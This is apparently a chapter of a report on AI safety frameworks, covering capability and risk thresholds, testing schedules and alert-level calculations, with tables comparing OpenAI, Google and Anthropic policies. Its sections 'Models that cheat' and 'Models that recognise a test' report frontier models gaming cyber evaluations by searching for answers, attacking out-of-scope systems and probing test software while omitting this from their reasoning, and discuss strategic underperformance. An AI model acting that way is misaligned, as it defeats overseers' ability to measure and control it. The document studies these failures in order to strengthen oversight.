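A company whose models are well behind the frontier can't afford months of laboratory studies, and probably doesn't need them. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, starts with inexpensive tests and adds fuller measures only if the results call for them. The company may continue under the light rules while three things are true:

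- Its models score below a general capability threshold, set from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They also score well below human experts and earlier frontier models on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattack and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

If any of these conditions stops being true, the fuller measures take effect at once. These include serious efforts to elicit the models' capabilities, and the company must halt work if safeguards are missing. The company also forecasts how much training computation would take its models past the threshold, so that it has time to prepare.

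METR leaves the pass marks blank but gives reference scores, mostly from models released in 2024. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, for example, human experts scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and GPT-4o 57.4%. A small developer in late 2026 may find that its first model exceeds all the suggested limits. Raising them to match today's frontier would be a mistake. Several developers could not rule out dangerous abilities in the frontier models of 2025, so being a year behind the leaders no longer shows that a model is safe.

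The template offers a better way to save money. A company can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing it with an equally capable model that someone else has tested thoroughly. The company should still run its own inexpensive tests, in case its training data gave the model an unusual strength. METR warns that the template's fuller measures may not be enough for companies building the most advanced models.

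### A company that only uses frontier models

A bank or hospital that buys access to a model can't measure whether the model would help to make a weapon, so it must rely on the developer's published assessments. But the buyer decides which systems and data the model can access, and the developer can't see most of those decisions.

Two general standards can help a company organise this work. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In practice, a company assigns responsibility, lists its uses of AI and who they affect, tests them, and acts on the results. ISO 42001 is an international standard for a permanent AI management system, with a written policy, internal audits and regular improvement, and an outside body can certify that a company meets it. OpenAI cites both as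 influences on its legal framework. Neither sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, so they are better suited to companies that use AI than to those that build frontier models.

AI agents, which carry out tasks through software, need more specific rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that every agent have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Separate identities let investigators trace each action to the agent that took it, which they couldn't do if ten agents shared an employee's account. The paper also recommends enforcing the limits with controls outside the model, such as withholding a password, because an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. For agents that could do serious damage, it recommends a tested "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or stop them.

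Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. But OpenAI made similar changes to its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, reducing standing privileges and removing shared services that might be vulnerable.

Here is a one-page framework for an imaginary insurer that uses agents to process claims. The company would choose its own figures.

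| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | These rules apply to every AI model and agent that our staff or suppliers use on our data, including trials. |
| Risks | We guard against wrongful payments, leaks of customer data, unfair treatment of claimants, and damage to our systems or anyone else's. |
| Inventory | The head of technology lists each agent's supplier, model version, purpose, data and tools. Nobody may run an unlisted agent. |
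| Owners | One named employee answers for each agent, and a deputy covers absences. |
| Permissions | Each agent has its own account, which expires after 90 days unless the owner renews it. The claims agent may read claims and draft payments, but a person approves any payment above $500. |
| Changes | A new model version, tool or type of data needs the owner's approval. The owner first repeats our tests and reads the supplier's latest safety documents. |
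| Records | A system that agents cannot alter logs every payment, changed record and outside message. |
| Stopping | Any owner or member of the security team may suspend an agent without asking permission. The team practises this every three months. |
| Review | The board reviews these rules every year and after any serious incident. |

If the insurer later downloads an open-weight model and trains it further, it takes on some of a developer's responsibilities. The original developer's test results no longer fully describe the model, so the insurer should run the inexpensive tests in METR's template before using it.

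## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

For each risk in its framework, an organisation has to decide what will make it act. It can set a capability threshold, a description of something a model can do, such as carrying out a whole cyberattack alone. Or it can set a risk threshold, the highest probability it will accept of a given harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people.

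Older safety-critical industries use risk thresholds. American and European aviation regulators want any type of failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges reactors partly against a benchmark of one case of serious core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can work towards such figures because they have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and engines fail, which they can combine to estimate the risk for the whole machine.

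AI developers have no such records. Nobody has a count of AI-assisted catastrophes, attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them, and last year's model is a poor guide to this year's. Most frameworks therefore rely on capability thresholds, and the numbers in them usually give the size of a harm but not its probability. For example, OpenAI defines severe harm by a number of casualties and an amount of damage, but sets no maximum yearly probability for either.

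A capability threshold depends on a judgement about risk. If a company acts when a model can coach a novice through making a weapon, but not when it can answer undergraduate chemistry questions, the company has judged that the lesser ability adds an acceptably small risk. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that companies should make this judgement explicit by defining risk thresholds. They recommend that companies use these to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

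*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes a way to connect the two. The developer derives pairs of measurements from its risk tolerance. In each pair, a key risk indicator measures danger, for example through a score on a hacking test, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example through the share of attempted misuse they stop. Once the risk indicator passes a set value, the control indicator must reach its own set value, so a more capable model needs better safeguards.

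### An invented calculation

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses its model to carry out a mass-casualty attack. It estimates that ten groups a year will try, that its safeguards will fail against 5% of them, and that 0.2% of the groups that get past the safeguards will then succeed. The yearly risk is:

10 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

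This is ten times too high. The developer can't do much about how many groups try or how hard weapons are to build, so it has to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 5% to 0.5%. That brings the risk down to 10 × 0.005 × 0.002, or 1 in 10,000.

The 0.2% estimate is the weakest of the three. The table shows what happens if it is ten times too high or too low.

| Chance of success after getting past the safeguards | Yearly risk if safeguards fail 5% of the time | Failure rate needed to meet the tolerance |
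|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.2% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 1 in 100 | 0.05% |

The same safeguards could therefore be just good enough or a hundred times too weak. If the estimated number of attempts could also be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

The developer can directly test only one of these inputs, how often the safeguards fail. To be 95% confident that they fail less than 0.5% of the time, it would need about 600 independent attempts to break them, all unsuccessful, or about 6,000 for 0.05%. Even then, real attackers might be more persistent than the testers. No experiment can measure how often real attacks would succeed, so the developer has to estimate this from harmless laboratory studies and a short history of past attempts. The estimate could easily be too low, because groups skilled enough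 to defeat the safeguards are probably also better than average at the rest of an attack.

This is a strong argument against basing a release decision on a risk estimate alone. A manager who wants to launch could change the estimate from 0.2% to 0.02%, and the model would pass. Outsiders would struggle to prove the new figure wrong.

But the calculation at least makes the assumption visible. Without it, the same manager could call the risk acceptable, and a critic would have no figure to dispute. Some of its conclusions also hold however bad the guesses are. For example, cutting the safeguards' failure rate by a factor of ten cuts this risk by a factor of ten.

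The developer can also work backwards to a capability threshold. Without safeguards, the risk from ten attempts a year would stay within the tolerance only if at most 0.001% of them succeeded. The developer can ask weapons experts which tasks a model would have to perform to raise the success rate above 0.001%, and require safeguards when a model can perform them.

Koessler and colleagues' approach therefore seems right for now. A company should act on capability thresholds, but publish the risk tolerance behind them and a range for its risk estimate. If it goes ahead when the top of the range is above the tolerance, it should explain why.

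### The companies' thresholds for cyberattack

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which it has since been rewriting, sets "High" and "Critical" levels.

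| Threshold | Wording | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model can exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards for this level |
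| Google, Critical Capability Level | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A recommended level of security; a safety case and internal review before external deployment |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google has no Tracked Capability Level for cyberattack, and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold at all.

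Suppose a model breaks into 8 of 20 well-defended test networks without help. OpenAI's staff would have to decide whether eight is "many", and whether success on test networks shows that the model could do the same to real critical systems. If they answer yes to both, development halts; otherwise, the model is probably at the High level, and development can continue with stronger security. The framework's most consequential decision therefore depends on some of its least precise words. This problem is no longer remote, because OpenAI's Astra model met the Critical threshold in September 2026.

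The condition for ending the halt is also loosely worded. Taken alone, it would let OpenAI resume development once it had written a standard for Critical safeguards, even if it could not meet it. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A company borrowing this wording should put both conditions in the same sentence.

Google's wording is closer to a risk threshold, because "expected harm" combines the size of a harm with its probability, but the threshold gives no number for either. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". When it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may also consider whether another company's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much danger one more model adds,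 but it also means that a careless competitor can lower the standard Google has to meet.

Google has no tracked level for cyberattack, which is hard to justify. It introduced tracked levels because significant harm may begin below the critical level, and this is at least as true of hacking as of weapons. A model might help criminals shut down one hospital without ever reaching the critical level. Google says it may add tracked levels for more risks, and cyberattack should come first.

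### The companies' thresholds for AI research

All three companies have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Google also has a tracked level for models that might evade oversight, which it treats as an earlier stage of the same group of risks.

| Threshold | Wording | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
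| OpenAI, Critical | The model is "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security standards |
| Google, Tracked Capability Level | Without added safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including from internal use, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
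| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has left AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Security level 3; a safety case and review before external or high-risk internal deployment |
| Google, automation | The model can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | The same review; security level 4, if the whole industry adopts it |
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company will "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal red-teaming and externally reviewed risk reports |

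Google's security levels broadly follow a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which a higher level protects the weights from more capable thieves.

The three companies could respond differently to the same facts. If AI doubled the pace of progress at a company and the trend seemed likely to accelerate, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google's staff would have to decide whether a doubling was "substantial".

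The thresholds also differ in timing. Anthropic can act on a forecast, whereas Google's acceleration level applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress, so it can't give advance warning. OpenAI calls its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, one that shows up after the event, and pairs it with the superhuman research agent as a leading indicator.

Anthropic's definition of a doubling is the most exact of the three. In its example, the computation used for training triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computation increases ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) increase. Anthropic compares the current rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

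This precision did not settle every case. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools brought it back to its old level. The tools have doubled the rate from what it would have been without them, but progress is no faster than before the shortage. In July 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to clarify that such cases don't count, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The exclusion is reasonable for that purpose, but a company in this position could depend heavily on AI to do its research without having crossed the threshold.

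Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not automatically stop development or deployment. The table lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet them alone. One is that a developer should have a strong argument that even thieves backed by leading states could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

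### When a developer cannot rule out a crossing

Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is often inconclusive. The tests may be too easy, or a laboratory study may suggest that the model helps novices without showing how much. A framework therefore has to specify whether to treat the threshold as crossed in such cases.

The developers that strengthened safeguards as a precaution in 2025 treated doubt as a reason to act. Anthropic's policy at the time let a model keep the existing safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, as Anthropic put it, so the company had to show that the model was below them. Google's tracked level for evading oversight has a similar effect, because it applies when the company "cannot rule out" the danger.

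By contrast, Anthropic meets its current threshold for AI research only if "we determine" that one of the conditions holds, so a doubtful case stays below the threshold. But for AI systems that might sabotage their developer's work, Anthropic asks for a safety argument once serious sabotage is "plausible". One policy can therefore contain both rules, so readers need to check which one applies to each risk.

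Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold should often be enough to trigger action. Suppose that wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe would be 20 times as bad as wrongly treating a safe model as dangerous. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, treating it as dangerous has the lower expected loss when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 in 21 (about 5%). In this example, a developer that waited until a crossing was more likely than not would act far too late.

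Halting development is much more expensive than adding a safeguard. If the ratio in that example were only 2 to 1, the developer should halt once the probability passed one third. So a company could reasonably add safeguards when it can't rule out a crossing, but wait for stronger evidence before halting development. This doesn't hold for irreversible harms, which may still be far greater than the losses from a halt.

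The main objection to a "cannot rule out" rule is that it may eventually apply to every model, once the inexpensive tests become so easy that they can't show any model is safe. If every new model counts as crossing the threshold, the threshold no longer helps identify which models need the most attention, and staff may start to treat it as a formality.

The rule should therefore include a way to settle the question. It could read:

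> If the responsible team cannot give a convincing written argument that a model is below a threshold, we apply the safeguards for that threshold. The team names the study that would settle the question and the date by which it will finish. We remove the safeguards only if the study shows that the model is below the threshold.

An alert level set well below the threshold would let the team start the study early. If the company can't think of any study that would settle the question, it should treat the threshold as crossed and spend the money on safeguards instead.

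### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In November 2026, in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic gave the clearest example so far of a company meeting a threshold because of what it expected. Zinner (2026) compared successive versions of these documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy.

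On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. In the passage Zinner quotes, it based this judgement on its general pace of progress and the abilities it expected later models to have, not on anything its existing models had done. The day before, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It had also concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, did not meet the threshold and was not close to replacing the company's research staff.

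These statements are compatible, because a company can expect its research to accelerate before any one model has caused it to. Evidence from the summer also suggested that the threshold was close. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter.

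People who read the same wording disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded on 6 November that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the unredacted report. Zinner reports that most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

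Anthropic was right to count expected progress, as well as measured progress, towards a threshold. By the time faster progress shows up on a benchmark, the research behind it is finished, and new security or monitoring may take months to build. A company that waited for proof would already have the models while it was still building protections for them.

Outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a test result. The filing did not name the future models or give the size or timing of the expected acceleration. Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts for future models were also among the material METR could not discuss publicly. The announcement could be a candid early warning, but it could also appeal to investors, who might well see accelerating research as a reason to buy shares. However, companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in such documents.

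It is also unclear which duties have begun. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. This duty may not yet apply if the company has met the threshold but none of its present models has. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December its website still had the July version of the policy.

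A framework that lets a company declare a threshold met because it expects to reach it should therefore list the duties that begin on the day of that decision, even if no existing model has crossed the threshold. It should also require the company to publish the forecast behind the decision, with a measure of progress, a range and a date. For example, Anthropic could have written that it expected a given measure to grow at two to three times its earlier rate by July 2027. If some of the figures would help competitors, the company could give them to an outside reviewer and publish the reviewer's verdict when the date arrives.

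## Testing often enough to notice a crossed threshold

A threshold is useless if nobody notices that a model has crossed it. The framework should therefore specify, before any results come in, what the developer tests, when, how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities, and which result counts as an alert. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch can choose an easier test.

### What to test, and when

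Google ties its alert thresholds to its testing schedule. Their purpose is to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This is the right idea, because a company that tests rarely needs an earlier warning than one that tests often. Google says it may test more often, or move the alert, if fast progress makes its safety buffer too thin. A stronger framework would replace "may" with a schedule, such as this one:

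| When | What to run | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Every three months during training, and after each reinforcement learning run | Quick automated tests for every listed risk | Standard tools and a large computation budget |
| Before internal deployment | Full tests of cyberattack, AI research and evasion of oversight | All the tools and permissions that staff will give the model |
| Before release | Full tests of every listed risk | The best available prompts and tools, and further training to remove refusals |
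| After an update or a new tool | Quick tests, then full tests if any score rises by more than a set amount | The same as before release |
| Every three months after release | Full tests of the strongest released model | Any new methods that outsiders have found |

The last row is there because people find better tools for a model after its release, and computation gets cheaper.

Testers should try about as hard as the most determined person likely to misuse the model. Google accepts that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers, so its tests have to be conservative. AI research is an exception, because Google doesn't expect anyone else to work much harder at automating it. For that risk, Google can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work.

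The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries hard to imitate real attackers. In one cyber exercise, it gave seven models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, although such a test can itself do harm.

### How fast ability grows

To decide how often to test, a developer needs an estimate of how fast models improve. METR produces the best-known one. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

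METR's estimate of the doubling time has changed a lot. In March 2025 it was about seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and found 131 days for models released since 2023, but 89 days for those released since 2024. The choice of tasks and period clearly affects the estimate, while the way analysts treat the times humans take to complete the tasks seems to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

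### Calculating the alert level

If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows between tests by a factor of 2 to the power of (interval ÷ 3.6):

Six months between tests: 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

Three months between tests: 2^(3 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 1.8

The alert must also leave time to install safeguards. Suppose a company tests every three months and needs two months to install the safeguards. In the worst case, its best model scores just below the alert level, nobody tests again for three months, and the safeguards then take another two. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.6, in those five months. The alert level should therefore be 1 ÷ 2.6, or about 38%, of the threshold.

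If the threshold were the ability to do 40-hour tasks, for example, the alert would be set at about 15 hours. If a company's best model scored just under 15 hours on 1 January, its best model would reach nearly 27 hours by 1 April, when the next test would set off the alert, and about 39 hours by 1 June, when the safeguards would be ready.

| Time between tests | Alert level if safeguards take two months | Alert level if safeguards take six months |
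|---|---|---|
| One month | 56% of threshold | 26% |
| Three months | 38% | 18% |
| Six months | 21% | 10% |

Installing safeguards a month faster helps as much as shortening the interval between tests by a month. A company whose safeguards take six months to build would gain more by doing four months of that work in advance than by testing monthly instead of quarterly.

An out-of-date doubling time can make the alert come too late. With METR's old figure of seven months, the same company would have set its alert at 61% of the threshold. At the present pace, the successor to a model just below that level would cross the threshold in about eleven weeks, before the next quarterly test. The framework should therefore include the formula and require staff to recalculate the alert level whenever the doubling-time estimate changes.

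Progress also comes in jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and that METR's estimate rose from about five hours to about 12. That is an increase by a factor of 2.4, whereas steady doubling every 3.6 months would have given a factor of 1.6. This is a good reason to test at the end of each stage of training as well as at regular intervals, and to treat 38% as the highest sensible alert level.

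### What task length leaves out

The length of the tasks a model can complete is only an indirect measure of dangerous ability. A model that can do 27 hours of programming may be poor at helping someone grow a virus, while one limited to much shorter tasks might give a novice crucial advice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers, and warned that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work.

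Dangerous abilities can also improve at their own rates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time for cyber tasks of eight months in November 2025, then 4.7 months in February 2026. A developer should estimate the doubling time separately for each risk where it has enough data. Where it doesn't, 3.6 months is a reasonable assumption.

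The 38% figure also assumes that equal multiples of task length mean roughly equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty is much steadier, so the calculation suits thresholds measured in hours.

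An alert set at 38% of the pass mark doesn't suit a multiple-choice test, because that score might be little better than guessing. For such a test, a developer can plot the scores of its past models and set the alert at the score that leaves about five months of progress before the pass mark.

### Too little computation

A test can miss an ability if the testers stop the model too early. They usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) raised this limit step by step on tests of cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare, and recorded how the results changed.

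Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, but in healthcare every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

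Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest ones first. AISI compared 211 software tasks with 78 cyber tasks and found that the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. One simulated cyberattack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI measured time horizons as the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the best models, the time horizon rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer that used the smaller budget would have underestimated those models' time horizons by a factor of about seven, while the buffer calculated above allows for a factor of only 2.6.

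The larger budget also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of extra computation. If the same correction applied to METR's figure, the doubling time would be 2.25 months, and the alert level should fall from 38% to 21%.

Testers can easily spot this failure by trying several budgets and checking whether the score is still rising at the largest one. The framework should require them to raise the budget until the score levels off. If they can't, they should report the score as a minimum and say that they cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

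In earlier work, AISI suggested finding the budget that minimises the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts. This is a sensible way to avoid waste, but a poor stopping point for the most severe risks, because a government that wants to break into a power grid may be willing to pay much more than the minimum.

### Tests that have become too easy

By early 2026, METR's own tests were close to saturation. Its task set included 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these and had estimated the times for the rest.

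A saturated test gives estimates with very wide margins of error. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. If the threshold were 40 hours and the alert level 15, the central estimate would not have set off the alert, even though the interval included values well above the threshold. A developer should compare the alert level with the top of the interval. If this sets off alerts all the time, the developer needs a better test.

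Results also start to depend on analysts' choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of older models less. ErnestScribbler found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore a better guide than any one model's score, which is a problem because an alert depends on that score.

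Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Public models already succeed on half of 27-hour tasks, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months, so the best model would succeed on half of the new tasks within about a month.

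Google's framework allows the company to change an alert threshold when a model sets off the alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable when the old test was too easy, but repeated changes could let a model approach the critical level without ever reaching a firm limit. A developer should raise an alert threshold only when it has a harder test that the model clearly fails.

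### Models that cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, also published in July 2026, reports on cyber tasks in which models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated system. AISI counts it as cheating when a model breaks the rules of a task, or goes outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The researchers used a second AI system to search the records for cheating, and checked that system against examples they had found by hand.

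Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that the study covered five models, with 475 test runs for each. All five tried to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7.8%, or about 37, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations*. The true rates could be higher, because the AI monitor may have missed some attempts.

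The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for answers. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal.

When the researchers asked the models about the cheating, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and some models considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead. Testers therefore have to examine what the models did. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found agents cheating and has built a tool to search its old test records for such cases.

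Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a crossed threshold. But if testers correct for this by counting every cheating run as a failure, they may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Until they can repair the test and run it again, it is safer to calculate one score with cheating runs counted as successes and another with them counted as failures, and to act if the higher score reaches the alert level.

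### Models that recognise a test

Underperformance is harder to detect, because a model that hides an ability during a test gets the same result as a safe one. It may also be hard to prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside an isolated test system, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it, despite precautions taken by staff.

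When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about factors that could make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. AISI's later findings give reason to doubt the reasoning review, because a model that can cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning might also underperform without mentioning it.

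A developer can also check whether the model scores far lower on dangerous tasks than on harmless tasks that need similar skills. Another sign is a large jump in score after a little further training, which suggests that the model already had the ability. Neither sign proves intent, but either should lead the developer to reject a reassuring result.

### Deadlines that cut testing short

All these checks take time. AISI warns that faster model releases may put outside evaluators under too much pressure to do the verification that a reliable result needs. Cheating adds to the work, and AISI says it seriously affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's own testers presumably face at least as much pressure, because their colleagues are waiting to launch.

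A rushed test may still produce a normal-looking score. The test records contain the signs of rushing, such as a smaller budget than planned, unread transcripts, or an abandoned study. The framework should require testers to publish the list of planned tests next to the list of completed ones. It should also count any missed test date as an alert, so that managers gain nothing by letting a test run late.

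### When models pass every test

Once inexpensive tests no longer help, one alternative is a trial with people, such as the laboratory study in the weapons example. If the trial takes four months, the best models will have more than doubled their time horizon by the time it ends, so the result will describe an outdated model.

The company also has to decide what to do while it waits for the trial. If it tests every three months, waits four months for the trial and only then spends two months installing safeguards, its alert level has to be 18% of the threshold. If it installs the safeguards while the trial runs, the level can stay at 38%. The rule of treating doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold as a crossing therefore lets the company wait until models are much closer to the threshold before it has to act.

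Experts can also grade work that a computer can't check. METR has begun to do this with tasks related to AI research, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks reveal limits that programming tests no longer show. But grading each answer takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree about what is useful.

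Records of what models do in real work can differ considerably from benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's task lengths. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks and that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do.

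This is a serious objection to predicting the date of a catastrophe from METR's chart. A criminal group attacking a real company would also face messy conditions, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. But the objection is a weak reason to relax an alert level, because staff doing ordinary work don't try to draw out everything a model can do and rarely ask it to attack anyone. Field data also arrive only after people have started to use the model, so they are more useful for deciding whether it has crossed a threshold than for deciding when to start checking.

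The remaining method is expert judgement on all the evidence together. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how uncertain this can be, even with access to a company's private data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so the interval extends well to either side of it. METR reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so few outsiders can form their own view.

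A framework can still make such judgements more disciplined. Each assessor could write down a probability that the model has crossed the threshold, with reasons, before hearing the others' views. The company would then compare these figures with a limit set in advance, such as the 5% in the earlier example. If the figures ranged from 2% to 30%, the company should install the safeguards and find out what the assessors disagreed about.

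## Choosing safeguards and showing that they are enough

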